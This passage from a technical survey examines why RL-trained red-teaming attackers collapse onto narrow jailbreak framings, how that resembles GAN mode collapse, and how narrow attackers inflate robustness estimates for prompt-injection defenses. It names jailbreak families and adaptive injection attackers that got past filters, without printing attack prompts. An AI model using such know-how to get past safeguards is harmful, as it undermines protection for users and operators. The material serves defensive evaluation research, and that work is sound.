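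Researchers also disagree about how much the form of the penalty matters. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to the direction of the KL divergence, since the usual direction favors concentrating on one good solution, and proposes approximating the opposite direction. GX-Chen and colleagues find that a weak penalty in either direction can produce a concentrated optimum. They argue that direction matters less than the size of the penalty and the gaps between rewards.

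### How GRPO reinforces what already works

Many recent attackers, including those of Tava and of Bullwinkel and colleagues, learn through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, and training scores each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attack $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attacks with positive scores more likely and attacks with negative scores less likely. If all the rewards are equal, $\sigma_r$ is zero, and developers set every score to zero, so the group provides no training signal.

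Suppose a group of eight attacks contains six fiction attacks and one translation attack that succeed, and one other attack that fails. Each success scores about 0.38. The translation attack gets no extra credit for being the only one of its kind, and the six fiction attacks together push the attacker toward fiction roughly six times as hard as the one translation attack pushes it toward translation. The next group will probably contain more fiction, and a later one may contain no translation, leaving the attacker no chance to learn that translation works. If a group consists of eight fiction attacks and all of them succeed, every score is zero, and nothing pushes the attacker to try anything else on that request.

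The loop can also start when almost every attack fails. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used standard GRPO to train a prompt injection attacker against the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The attacker overfitted to the few injections that happened to work, which lowered its entropy. Its next attacks were more alike and so less likely to uncover new injections that worked, which lowered the entropy further. Its average reward stayed near zero throughout, so it became narrow without ever becoming effective. *PISmith*'s remedy includes an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy gets low.

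Studies of mathematical reasoning show a similar pattern. *EEPO* (2025) found that entropy under GRPO fell steeply within the first few training steps, despite an entropy bonus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traced the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Entropy collapsed most severely when the model trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and stayed high when it trained only on those with zero or negative advantages. Most of the narrowing thus appears to come from reinforcing successes. However, both papers measured token entropy rather than variety of technique.

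The loop doesn't necessarily stall training. In Tava's runs, the share of groups with unequal rewards rose from 39% to 89% as the attackers improved, so they still had plenty to learn from while their attacks grew more alike.

### Early evidence from 2022

The trade-off between success and variety appeared in some of the first work on automated red teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions meant to draw offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. They first prompted the attacker, then fine-tuned it on the questions that had worked, and finally applied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They added the penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward question, and they tried three strengths.

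| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher means more repetitive) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Penalty weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |

Lowering the penalty's weight from 0.40 to 0.35 doubled the success rate and made the questions far more repetitive. At 0.30, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries. The penalty kept the questions varied but considerably lowered measured success, so a developer who chose a setting by success rate alone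 would have picked the most repetitive attacker.

*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment on a much smaller scale, with mixed results. In one version, reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies from 42% to 69% and Self-BLEU from 51 to 59. In another, the rate of offensive replies rose only from 3.7% to 4.2%, and Self-BLEU fell from 45 to 39. Two runs are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that an attacker's outputs become less varied when it finds an attack that works.

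### AdvGRPO

Unlike these two studies, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender on the narrowed attacks, using a method they call AdvGRPO. They paired an attacker that had already learned to write single-message attacks with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model, as the defender. The two took turns learning, ten steps at a time, for up to 500 steps. A judge model rewarded the attacker for eliciting harmful answers and, with half the weight, for writing prompts that were coherent and faithful to the request and the assigned strategy. The defender earned rewards for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests well. The second reward kept it from learning to refuse everything.

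The researchers report that attackers trained this way tend to collapse onto a narrow set of framings. Their detailed measurements, including the run of thrillers and crime novels, come from attackers that trained alone against a fixed GPT-4.1, so narrowing doesn't require a changing defender. The researchers give no diversity score for the untrained attacker, so it is unknown how much variety was lost. Tava's co-training runs, which kept 61% to 63% of the original spread, provide some of the missing information.

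In the GPT-4.1 experiment, neither the entropy bonus nor entropy balancing brought back varied strategies. The bonus was also hard to tune. Raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made it overwhelm the reward, and the attacker produced incoherent text. Entropy balancing had almost nothing to correct, because the updates that raised entropy and those that lowered it were already nearly balanced.

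The formula for the penalized optimum suggests why the bonus fell short. Rewarding entropy amounts to using a reference model that treats every possible text as equally likely. A family's share then depends on its reward and on how many texts belong to it, so an attacker can earn the bonus by varying plot and character within a single framing. Bullwinkel and colleagues also attribute the problem to the reward, which favors any framing that reliably works and doesn't encourage alternatives.

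The resulting defender was much safer on some benchmarks than on others. The table gives the share of prompts that drew harmful content. AdvGame, another method that trains an attacker and a defender together, started from the same defender.

| Benchmark | Before training | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
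| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 10.3% |

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of jailbreak prompts circulated online. AdvGRPO removed about three quarters of the failures on HarmBench but only about two fifths of those on DAN. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated a shorter version of the training with three random seeds, with failure rates averaging 4.9% on HarmBench and 22.9% on DAN. This model can do better on DAN, since its failure rate there was 10.3% with AdvGame.

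Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the narrow attacks may explain the poor result on DAN. Their explanation is consistent with a stronger attacker helping less on DAN. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with the 14-billion-parameter one lowered the HarmBench rate from 8.1% to 4.7%, but the DAN rate only from 25.7% to 24.0%. However, DAN prompts may differ from the training attacks in length, style or other ways that have little to do with how many framings the attacker used. AdvGame also differs from AdvGRPO in more than the variety of its attacks, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause. A proper test would train the same defender against two attackers that succeed equally often but differ in variety.

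The researchers changed their procedure to stop training once the attack reward leveled off, because they thought further steps would only risk overfitting the defender to a narrow set of strategies.

### When one strong attack is enough

A narrow attacker does little harm against a single, fixed defender if it has found the strongest attack. If fiction succeeds 90% of the time and nothing does better, an attacker that writes only fiction measures the worst-family success correctly, and adding weaker families would lower its average. But the attacker has to find the strongest family first, and it may spend a long time on a weaker one, as in the example that began with 60% translation.

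The reply fails once the developer patches the defender. Suppose that training on fiction attacks cuts their success rate from 90% to 2% and leaves translation at 80%. Translation is now the strongest attack, though neither the attacker nor its technique has changed. Similarly, the Fake Chain-of-Thought attack seldom works on GPT‑5.6 Sol now that OpenAI has trained against it, so the strongest attack on that model is probably a different one.

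In principle, the attacker can keep training, since the same objective now favors translation. How soon it switches depends on how often it still tries translation. At $\beta=0.05$, 12% of its attacks are translations, or about two in every group of 16, so it should switch quickly. If the developer patches translation as well, the best remaining option is claims of authority, which succeed 30% of the time. But the attacker uses them in only one attack in 185,000. If it writes 1,536 attacks per update, as Tava's did, it would need about 120 updates to try one. Until then, its success rate would stay near zero, even though the defender would still be vulnerable to a known technique.

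A changing defender can therefore reward variety, but only if the attacker still has enough variety left to respond. Training against several defenders at once also seems to help. In its work on GPT-Red, OpenAI started with preliminary runs against a single defender, then found that a varied group discouraged the attacker from collapsing onto one universally strong attack.

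## Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks

The chase between a narrow attacker and a defender that keeps patching has a well-studied precedent in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is a pair of neural networks that learns to produce new samples, usually images, resembling a set of real ones. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into samples. The discriminator $D$ gives each sample a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. The two train against each other on one objective:

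$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\; V(G,D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\ln D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator raises $V$ by rating real samples high and generated ones low. The generator lowers $V$ by producing samples that the discriminator rates highly, so it corresponds to the attacker.

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) showed that this game lets the generator recover the whole distribution of the real data if both networks have enough capacity. In practice, generators often cover only part of it. A mode is a cluster of similar samples in the real data, such as images of a handwritten 7. Mode collapse occurs when a generator leaves out some of these modes.

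### The ring of eight clusters

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) showed the problem on data simple enough to plot. The real samples were points in a plane, drawn from eight small Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters arranged in a circle. An ordinary GAN put almost all its points on one cluster at a time. When the discriminator learned to recognize these points as fake, the generator moved to another cluster, and it continued around the circle without ever spreading its points across all the clusters.

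Two clusters are enough to see why. Suppose that A and B each hold half the real data, and that the discriminator currently rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. As with an attacker that earns reward only for success, the generator does best to put everything on the top-rated option, so it produces only A. The discriminator's best reply to any generator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)}$$

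which now comes to 1/3 for A and 1 for B. The generator switches entirely to B, the ratings swap, and the cycle repeats.

In the objective, $\min_G\max_D V$, the minimum is on the outside, so the generator should minimize $V$ against the discriminator's best response to its distribution. Producing only A would leave $V$ at −0.95 after that response, while an even split lowers it to −1.39, the lowest possible value. If we swap the order to $\max_D\min_G$, the generator optimizes against a fixed discriminator, and sending every $z$ to one point becomes optimal. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that training by alternating or simultaneous gradient steps doesn't clearly favor either order. Researchers hope training will behave like $\min_G\max_D$, but it often behaves like $\max_D\min_G$. Metz and colleagues describe each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse toward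 a single point.

Smaller steps don't necessarily help. In the tutorial's simplest game, one player picks $x$ to minimize $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximize it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, but with infinitesimally small gradient steps the players circle it forever at a constant distance.

*Multi-Generator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) mentions a second possible cause of mode collapse. Against an ideal discriminator, the generator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which may favor covering a few modes well over covering all of them. Goodfellow doubts that this is the cause, since GANs that minimize other divergences also collapse, and generators often end up with even fewer modes than this divergence would favor.

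### A discriminator that forgets

On the ring, the generator eventually returns to clusters the discriminator had already learned to reject. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to forgetting. The discriminator normally trains on the generator's current output, and neural networks tend to lose old skills while learning new ones.

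To demonstrate the forgetting, they trained a GAN on handwritten digits and saved a set of 70,000 fake digits at regular intervals. They then trained a fresh discriminator on each set in turn and tested it on the earlier ones. Each time, it became much worse at recognizing the previous set's fakes. The drop was smaller when they added a penalty for changing the parameters that had mattered most for earlier sets. *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) also connects the two problems and finds that forgetting can keep training from converging.

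Forgetting probably explains only part of the cycling. In the two-cluster example, the discriminator always responds perfectly to the current generator, and the cycle continues anyway. Once the generator has left A, every sample found there is real, so a high rating for A is correct. Memory still helps, because a discriminator that took account of both phases, A only and B only, would rate the clusters equally, and the generator could not lower its loss by switching between them.

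On the eight-cluster ring, Liang and colleagues' memory penalty raised the average Inception Score, a rough measure of quality and variety, from 2.8 to 7.7. Real data scores about 7.9. But a plain penalty on large parameters, without memory, reached 6.0, so part of the gain may come simply from constraining the discriminator.

### What a limited discriminator can't detect

Training can also settle down, look successful and still miss most of the data. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that this is possible whenever the discriminator has a limited size. Let $\mu$ be the real distribution and $\nu$ the generator's. In a simple version of their setup, the discriminator's success is the largest gap it can create between its average ratings of the two:

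$$d(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}D(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}D(x)\Big|$$

where $D$ ranges over all discriminators with $p$ parameters. Now imagine a generator that has only $m$ images, drawn at random from the real distribution, and outputs each of them equally often. With probability at least $1-e^{-p}$, the gap is no larger than $\varepsilon$ if

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

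Here $c$ is a constant, and $L$ limits how fast the discriminator's output can change as its parameters change. This is because a network with $p$ parameters can carry out only so many meaningfully different tests, and a random sample of this size gives nearly the right answer to all of them at once. Training the discriminator on more real images doesn't help, because it is limited by its size.

This is the closest formal parallel to false confidence in a defense, because the metric developers watch can be within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value even when the generator never produces the vast majority of possible images.

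The theorem shows that such a generator exists, but not that training will find it. The number $m$ is also large in absolute terms. For a discriminator with 4.3 million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 430 million, even before multiplying by the constant and the logarithm. That is tiny compared with the number of possible photographs of faces, but too large to explain why a generator produces samples from only one cluster out of eight.

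### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for the problem in working GANs. Nobody can list all the images a generator is able to produce, so they estimated the number (the support size) from how soon it repeats itself. In a room of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. Similarly, if a generator draws from $N$ equally likely images, the chance of at least one duplicate among $s$ samples is about

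$$1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\Big)$$

To estimate how many distinct images a GAN could produce (its support size), researchers generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed what a person would call the same image. They repeated this with new batches. If duplicates turn up in about half the batches of size $s$, the support size is roughly $s^2$.

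For DCGAN, a standard GAN design, trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, a batch of about 400 generated faces was enough for a 50% chance of a duplicate. That puts the support size below about $400^2 = 160{,}000$ (the formula gives about 115,000), which is less than the number of training photographs. With 640 faces, the chance of a duplicate rose to 90%, reasonably close to the 83% the formula predicts. The closest training photographs didn't match the duplicated faces, so the generator wasn't just copying. Another design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000, which implies a support size of about a million.

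The test can mislead if the generator strongly favors a few images. A generator that produced one face 10% of the time would soon repeat that face, even if it could also make billions of others. Arora and Zhang reasonably count this imbalance as a failure too. In a further, crude experiment, they found that the estimated support size grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off, as the theory suggests it might.

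### Remedies and what they achieved

Stacked MNIST is a common test of remedies for mode collapse. Each image combines three handwritten digits, one in each of the red, green and blue channels, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. Researchers use a digit classifier to count how many of these combinations the generator produces.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, observed that a discriminator that judges samples one at a time cannot push them apart. If one point looks most realistic, the discriminator pulls all the samples toward it. Their method, minibatch discrimination, computes how similar each sample is to the others in its batch and gives the discriminator this information as extra input, so that it can treat near-copies as a sign that the samples are generated.

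*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) achieves something similar more simply. It joins several samples into a pack, either all real or all generated, and has the discriminator judge the pack as a whole. Suppose again that the generator produces only A, and does it perfectly. A discriminator that sees one sample can accept every B and reject every A, so it accepts 50% of real samples and no generated ones. With pairs, it can accept any pair that contains a B, which is 75% of real pairs and still no generated ones. With packs of four, the figure is 94%. Larger packs therefore make collapse easier to detect and penalize the generator more for it.

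Unrolling tackles the order of moves directly. Before each generator update, Metz and colleagues simulate $K$ further updates of the discriminator and let the generator minimize

$$f_K(\theta_G,\theta_D)=V\big(\theta_G,\;\theta_D^{K}(\theta_G,\theta_D)\big)$$

where $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the two networks' parameters and $\theta_D^K$ is the discriminator after the simulated updates. The gradient passes through those updates, so it includes how the discriminator would react if the generator piled onto one mode. Training the discriminator for longer between generator updates would leave that reaction out. With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly covered the whole ring. The cost of each step grows in proportion to $K$.

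The table gives the average number of combinations found on stacked MNIST, out of 1,000, with deliberately small discriminators.

| | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Half its size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN (Metz and colleagues) | 30.6 | 628.0 |
| Unrolling, ten steps | 327.2 | 817.4 |
| Ordinary GAN (Lin and colleagues) | 78.5 | 487.7 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264.1 | 837.1 |
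| Packs of two | 484.5 | 840.7 |
| Packs of four | 667.4 | 820.2 |

Lin and colleagues took the unrolling results from the earlier paper but trained their own networks five times as long, so each remedy is best compared with the ordinary GAN from the same researchers. Relative to that baseline, all three remedies raise the count by a larger factor with the smaller discriminator. Their success also depends heavily on the setup. In another experiment with different networks, packs of two raised the count from 78.9 to all 1,000, whereas minibatch discrimination lowered it to 24.5. On a ring of eight clusters, packs of two covered 7.9 clusters on average, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary GAN and 4.3 for minibatch discrimination.

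Lin and colleagues also ran the birthday test on faces, with batches of 1,024. Depending on the discriminator's size, 42% to 100% of the ordinary GAN's batches contained near-duplicates, compared with 0% to 33% when the discriminator received images in pairs.

There is less evidence for replaying old samples. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier method that filled half of each discriminator batch with samples from past generators, since those samples are still fake. They preferred a penalty on the parameters because replay requires storage and leaves less room for current samples. They didn't measure replay, and their results don't include a count of modes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) reports that researchers use buffers of old generated samples in a related setting, where a generator makes training data to transfer knowledge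 from one model to another.

A mixture of generators could reduce mode collapse, since each generator could cover different modes. Arora and colleagues trained five generators and five discriminators together and raised the Inception Score on a set of small photographs from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN with five times as many parameters reached only 7.34, so the mixture itself seems to have helped. But in Arora and Zhang's birthday test, a mixture of three generators produced duplicate faces after as few samples as a single generator did. The mixture can also collapse. Some generators' mixture weights shrank during training, and Arora and colleagues had to add a term that kept the weights closer to equal.

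Gradient penalties limit how steeply the discriminator's output changes around its samples. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, use

$$R=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

once for real samples and once for generated ones, with $\gamma$ setting the strength. When the generator already matches the data, a flat discriminator has no slope to push it away again. With both penalties, an otherwise classic GAN trained stably but found only 693 of the 1,000 combinations. With the penalty on real samples alone, training broke down early.

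To get full coverage, Huang and colleagues also changed the loss function. With the classic loss, the discriminator can separate real from generated samples with a single boundary, and the generator can fool it by moving all its samples just across that boundary at one place. The newer loss rates each generated sample relative to a real one, which in effect keeps a boundary near every real sample. With this loss and both penalties, the generator produced all 1,000 combinations.

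### GANs in 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues built these changes into a model called R3GAN, which dropped many of the ad hoc tricks of earlier designs. On stacked MNIST, R3GAN generated all 1,000 combinations almost equally often, while StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier design, generated 940. Several other methods also generate all 1,000, so the count alone no longer distinguishes the best methods. The count also includes a combination even if it appears only once, and one of the other methods with a perfect count generated the combinations very unevenly.

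Real photographs have no such list of modes, so Huang and colleagues measured recall, which estimates how much of the variety in the real data the generator covers. R3GAN reached 0.59 on 64-by-64-pixel images from ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. An earlier GAN, BigGAN-deep, reached 0.48, and many diffusion models, the main rival method, reach about 0.63. The researchers hadn't yet tested R3GAN at higher ImageNet resolutions or on large-scale text-to-image generation.

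Other papers have used R3GAN, including *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), which generates images of embryos with it. But *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) notes that GANs are typically no longer the first choice for generative tasks, in part because of mode collapse, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls collapse the central concern with adversarial training.

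Severe mode collapse still occurs outside the standard image tests. *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)* (2025) generates records of household appliances' power use. The real data for a coffee maker contained six patterns of use, none of which made up more than 33% of the data. Each of the seven comparison methods produced one pattern in at least 91% of its output, and five produced only that pattern. The paper's own method produced all six because it sorted the data into groups before adversarial training, although one pattern still made up 59% of its output.

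A generator can cover every mode and still produce little variety within each one. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) distinguishes missing modes from lost variation within covered modes, and argues that the two problems respond to different remedies. An attacker has the second problem if it uses many named strategies but repeats the same persona and format within each.

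### How far the comparison with attackers goes

The comparison with GANs works best for the chase between the two players. An attacker that trains against a changing defender is much like the generator on the ring, and if the defender forgets how to stop old attacks, the attacker can return to them. Goodfellow lists training models to resist adversarial examples among the other games that would benefit from a better theory of when such training converges.

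Replaying old attacks to a defender is easier to justify than replaying old fakes to a discriminator. A discriminator that forgets to reject samples at A may be right, because real data lies there, but a defender that forgets to block a working attack is wrong.

GANs and attackers differ in what counts as full coverage. A GAN has real data, and its objective reaches the best value only when the generator reproduces that data in the right proportions, so a collapsed generator has failed to reach the optimum. An attacker rewarded only for success has no such target, and collapse can be its optimum. Someone recorded the coffee maker's other five patterns, so we know they are missing, but nobody has a dataset that contains every family of working attack.

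An image generator that learns from a reward might be a closer parallel to an attacker. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that such generators drift toward similar faces and camera angles when trained with GRPO, a method also used to train many attackers.

The theorem on limited discriminators carries over only in part. A larger discriminator could detect that most of the real data is missing, but a better judge of attacks would not detect that most attack families are missing, because it only decides whether each attack worked. The birthday test also needs some adjustment, because an attacker that endlessly rewords one technique would pass it unless the reviewers counted two attacks with the same technique as duplicates.

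A deployed defender also differs from a GAN discriminator in that it usually has to judge one input at a time. Minibatch discrimination and packing work because the discriminator can look at many samples at once and reject them for being alike. A defender shouldn't allow a prompt injection because it has seen no similar ones, or block a harmless question because many people ask it. During training, however, the developer can look at the whole batch, so they could put a check for repetition in the attacker's reward instead of in the defender.

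Unrolling is harder to adapt to attackers that write text, because it needs a gradient that runs from the discriminator's output back through the generated sample. This works for pixels but not directly for words. Text attackers usually learn from a score instead, which doesn't show how the defender would change in response.

Mode collapse is also easier to notice in a GAN than in an attacker used to train a defense. After GAN training, the developer usually keeps the generator, and anyone who looks at enough of its images may notice that they repeat. After adversarial training of a defense, the developer deploys the defender, and nothing visible in it shows which attacks the attacker never tried until someone else tries them.

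## How a narrow attacker inflates a robustness estimate

A developer who can't see which attacks the attacker never tried has to rely on the measured attack success rate (ASR). If the attacker tried only a narrow range of attacks, that rate can make the defense look far more robust than it is.

1. The evaluation covers only some attack families.
2. A real attacker may use any family that the threat model allows.
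3. Robustness is a worst-case property, because one family that works is enough to break the defender.
4. The measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on the true robustness. The bound is tight only if the evaluation covered the family that the defender resists least.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express the conclusion as an inequality. Let $R_c$ be the defender's survival rate against an attacker who uses only family $c$, but uses it as well as anyone could. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains every family and $S$ contains the ones in the evaluation, then

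$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}} R_c$$

because adding families to a list can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Many published figures are averages over attempts, which are more flattering still. If the evaluation's attacker devotes a share $w_c$ of its attempts to family $c$, then

$$\sum_{c\in S} w_c R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}} R_c$$

Averaging over the tested families causes the gap on the left, and leaving families out causes the gap on the right. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the risk measured with a given attacker the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. Nobody can compute it directly, but a developer can still ask whether the evaluation would have found a weakness if there were one.

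### A worked example

Suppose four families of attack work against a defender, and the attacker puts 95% of its attempts into family A and splits the rest evenly among the other three. The developer trains the defender on the attacker's output. Family A then almost stops working, but the other three work as well as before.

| | Share of attempts | Success before training | Success after training |
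|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 95% | 60% | 2% |
| Family B | 1.67% | 40% | 40% |
| Family C | 1.67% | 30% | 30% |
| Family D | 1.67% | 20% | 20% |
| **Measured ASR** | | **58.5%** | **3.4%** |
| **Worst-family success** | | **60%** | **40%** |

The measured rate after training is $0.95\times 2\% + 0.0167\times(40\%+30\%+20\%) = 3.4\%$. It has fallen by a factor of 17, while the success rate of an attacker who can choose its attack family has fallen by only a third. Within ten independent attempts, that attacker succeeds with probability $1-0.6^{10}$, or about 99%. The developer's attacker, which draws its families in the old proportions, would succeed within ten attempts only 29% of the time.

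Before training, the narrow attacker's figure was nearly correct (58.5% against 60%).

The real attacker doesn't need to know that B is now the best choice, because trying each family in turn succeeds 67% of the time within four attempts and 89% within eight.

The developer in this example could still discover the problem by sorting the results by family. In 1,000 attempts, A would produce about 19 successes from 950 tries, and the other three families together about 15 from 50. But if the attacker had collapsed completely onto A, the measured rate would be 2%, which looks even better, and the results would include no attempts from the other families. Even spreading the attempts equally across all four families would give an average of 23%, still well below 40%.

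### How well the premises hold

Research on prompt injection provides good evidence for the first premise. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into six classes and 34 techniques, using their own taxonomy. They report that the benchmarks developers usually use to test agent defenses cover only two to four of the six classes. Adaptive attackers cover more but still leave gaps. On AgentDojo, against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, three recent attackers each found working injections for at most 22 of the 34 techniques, while the researchers' own attacker, AutoPI, found them for 31. Each of the other three therefore missed at least nine techniques that worked on this model. The exact counts depend on the taxonomy and on a language model's labels.

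The second premise depends on how much access the attacker has. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that injections optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An attacker who can't query the target may therefore have few attack families that work. Failed attempts also give the target's owner a chance to notice the attack. Damianakis and Psounis let their attacker see the user's task and try hundreds of times, and warn that their results don't estimate real-world risk.

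But an attacker can be effective with limited access. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds one that is given only the success rate of each injection, without being told which defense it faces. In each of six rounds, a language model uses these scores to infer the likely type of defense and write a new injection. When one approach stops improving, the program makes the model try another. The results below show that this attacker got past several defenses that had blocked nearly every static attack.

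The third premise is more open to dispute. Uesato and colleagues focus on the worst case because a model with a low average risk can still fail badly on particular inputs, which matters if a single failure would be catastrophic. Many deployments don't carry that risk. A company whose chatbot receives thousands of clumsy attacks copied from the internet may care more about how many succeed than about what a determined expert could do. In the human competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, a defense called MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. People still broke it, but that reduction could prevent a lot of harm. The researchers also grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attacks.

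It is reasonable to care about the average case, but an average is only useful if it gives each family the weight that real attackers give it. In the worked example, the right average is 3.4% if real attackers also devote 95% of their attempts to family A, and 23% if they use the four families equally. Attackers have good reason to abandon a family that has stopped working. According to Damianakis and Psounis, attackers who faced a live defense used obfuscation, social engineering and imitation of the conversation's structure far more often than these techniques appear in curated datasets.

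Even a test that includes every family can overestimate robustness. The inequality assumes the best possible attack within each family, and real searches fall short of that. Google found that restricting an attacker to one family made it more successful than a general search. A real attacker can also use different families on different cases. If two families each break a different half of the cases, the worst-family success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both breaks every case.

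### Three sources of inflation

A robustness estimate can be too high because the test set is narrow, the training set is narrow, or the same attacker supplied both.

A narrow test set can make any defender look more robust than it is, however it was trained. Ma and colleagues compared AgentDojo's standard static attack, a single handwritten template, with their own adaptive attacker on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Switching to the adaptive attacker raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text for injections, from 0% to 28.0%. Against DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean the text, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Averaging over tasks also hid a weakness in PIGuard, which let through 17.3% of the adaptive attacks when the user had specified exactly what to do, but 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever a document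 said.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time, averaged over defenses, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. However, they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so some of the difference may come from the choice of cases.

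Optimizing an attack doesn't guarantee a good test either. Hofer and colleagues attacked an undefended Qwen3-4B with two automated methods. One uses a language model to rewrite injections and succeeded 45.2% of the time, while the other follows gradients and succeeded 24.1%. A tester who used only the gradient-based method would have thought the model considerably safer than it was.

A defender trained on a narrow set of attacks may learn to block only those attacks. This produces a weak defense, but it inflates the robustness estimate only if the test favors the same attack families. He et al. expanded a defender's training data with attacks from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The new attacks clustered on two templates. After training, the attack success rate for one family the defender had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a fresh search for attacks succeeded 40.0%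 of the time.

He et al. conclude that the defender learned brittle filters, but their other figures are more favorable. The attack success rate across the unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the fresh search had succeeded 57.5% of the time before training. So this narrow training helped overall, even though it made one unseen family of attacks more effective.

Learning to block one family may thus give some protection against others. In an unusually strong case, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training. Suppose that training on A in the worked example also halves the success rates of B, C and D. The attacker's best option then succeeds 20% of the time instead of 40%, but the measured ASR is 2.7% instead of 3.4%, or about 27 successes in 1,000 attempts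 instead of 34. Chance could easily produce that difference. The defense may well have generalized, but the narrow test can't show whether it did.

**Using the same attacker for training and testing** is harder to notice because holding back some of its attacks for testing looks like good practice. This guards against memorization, but the held-back attacks come from the same families in roughly the same proportions. In the worked example, a random split would make both sets about 95% family A, so the test would mostly measure whether the defender had learned to block A.

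*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured a comparable effect in classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One classifier's AUC was 0.997 on test prompts from the same datasets as its training prompts, but 0.912 on datasets excluded from training. It was therefore about 29 times as likely to rank a pair wrongly on the excluded datasets. Datasets differ in topic and style as well as attack technique, so the drop isn't purely an effect of new attack families.

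*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) directly tests a detector on attack families left out of training, though in a different field, network intrusion detection. The detector caught at least 94.6% of known attacks after an attacker had altered them slightly, but on average only 22.8% of traffic from the left-out families.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

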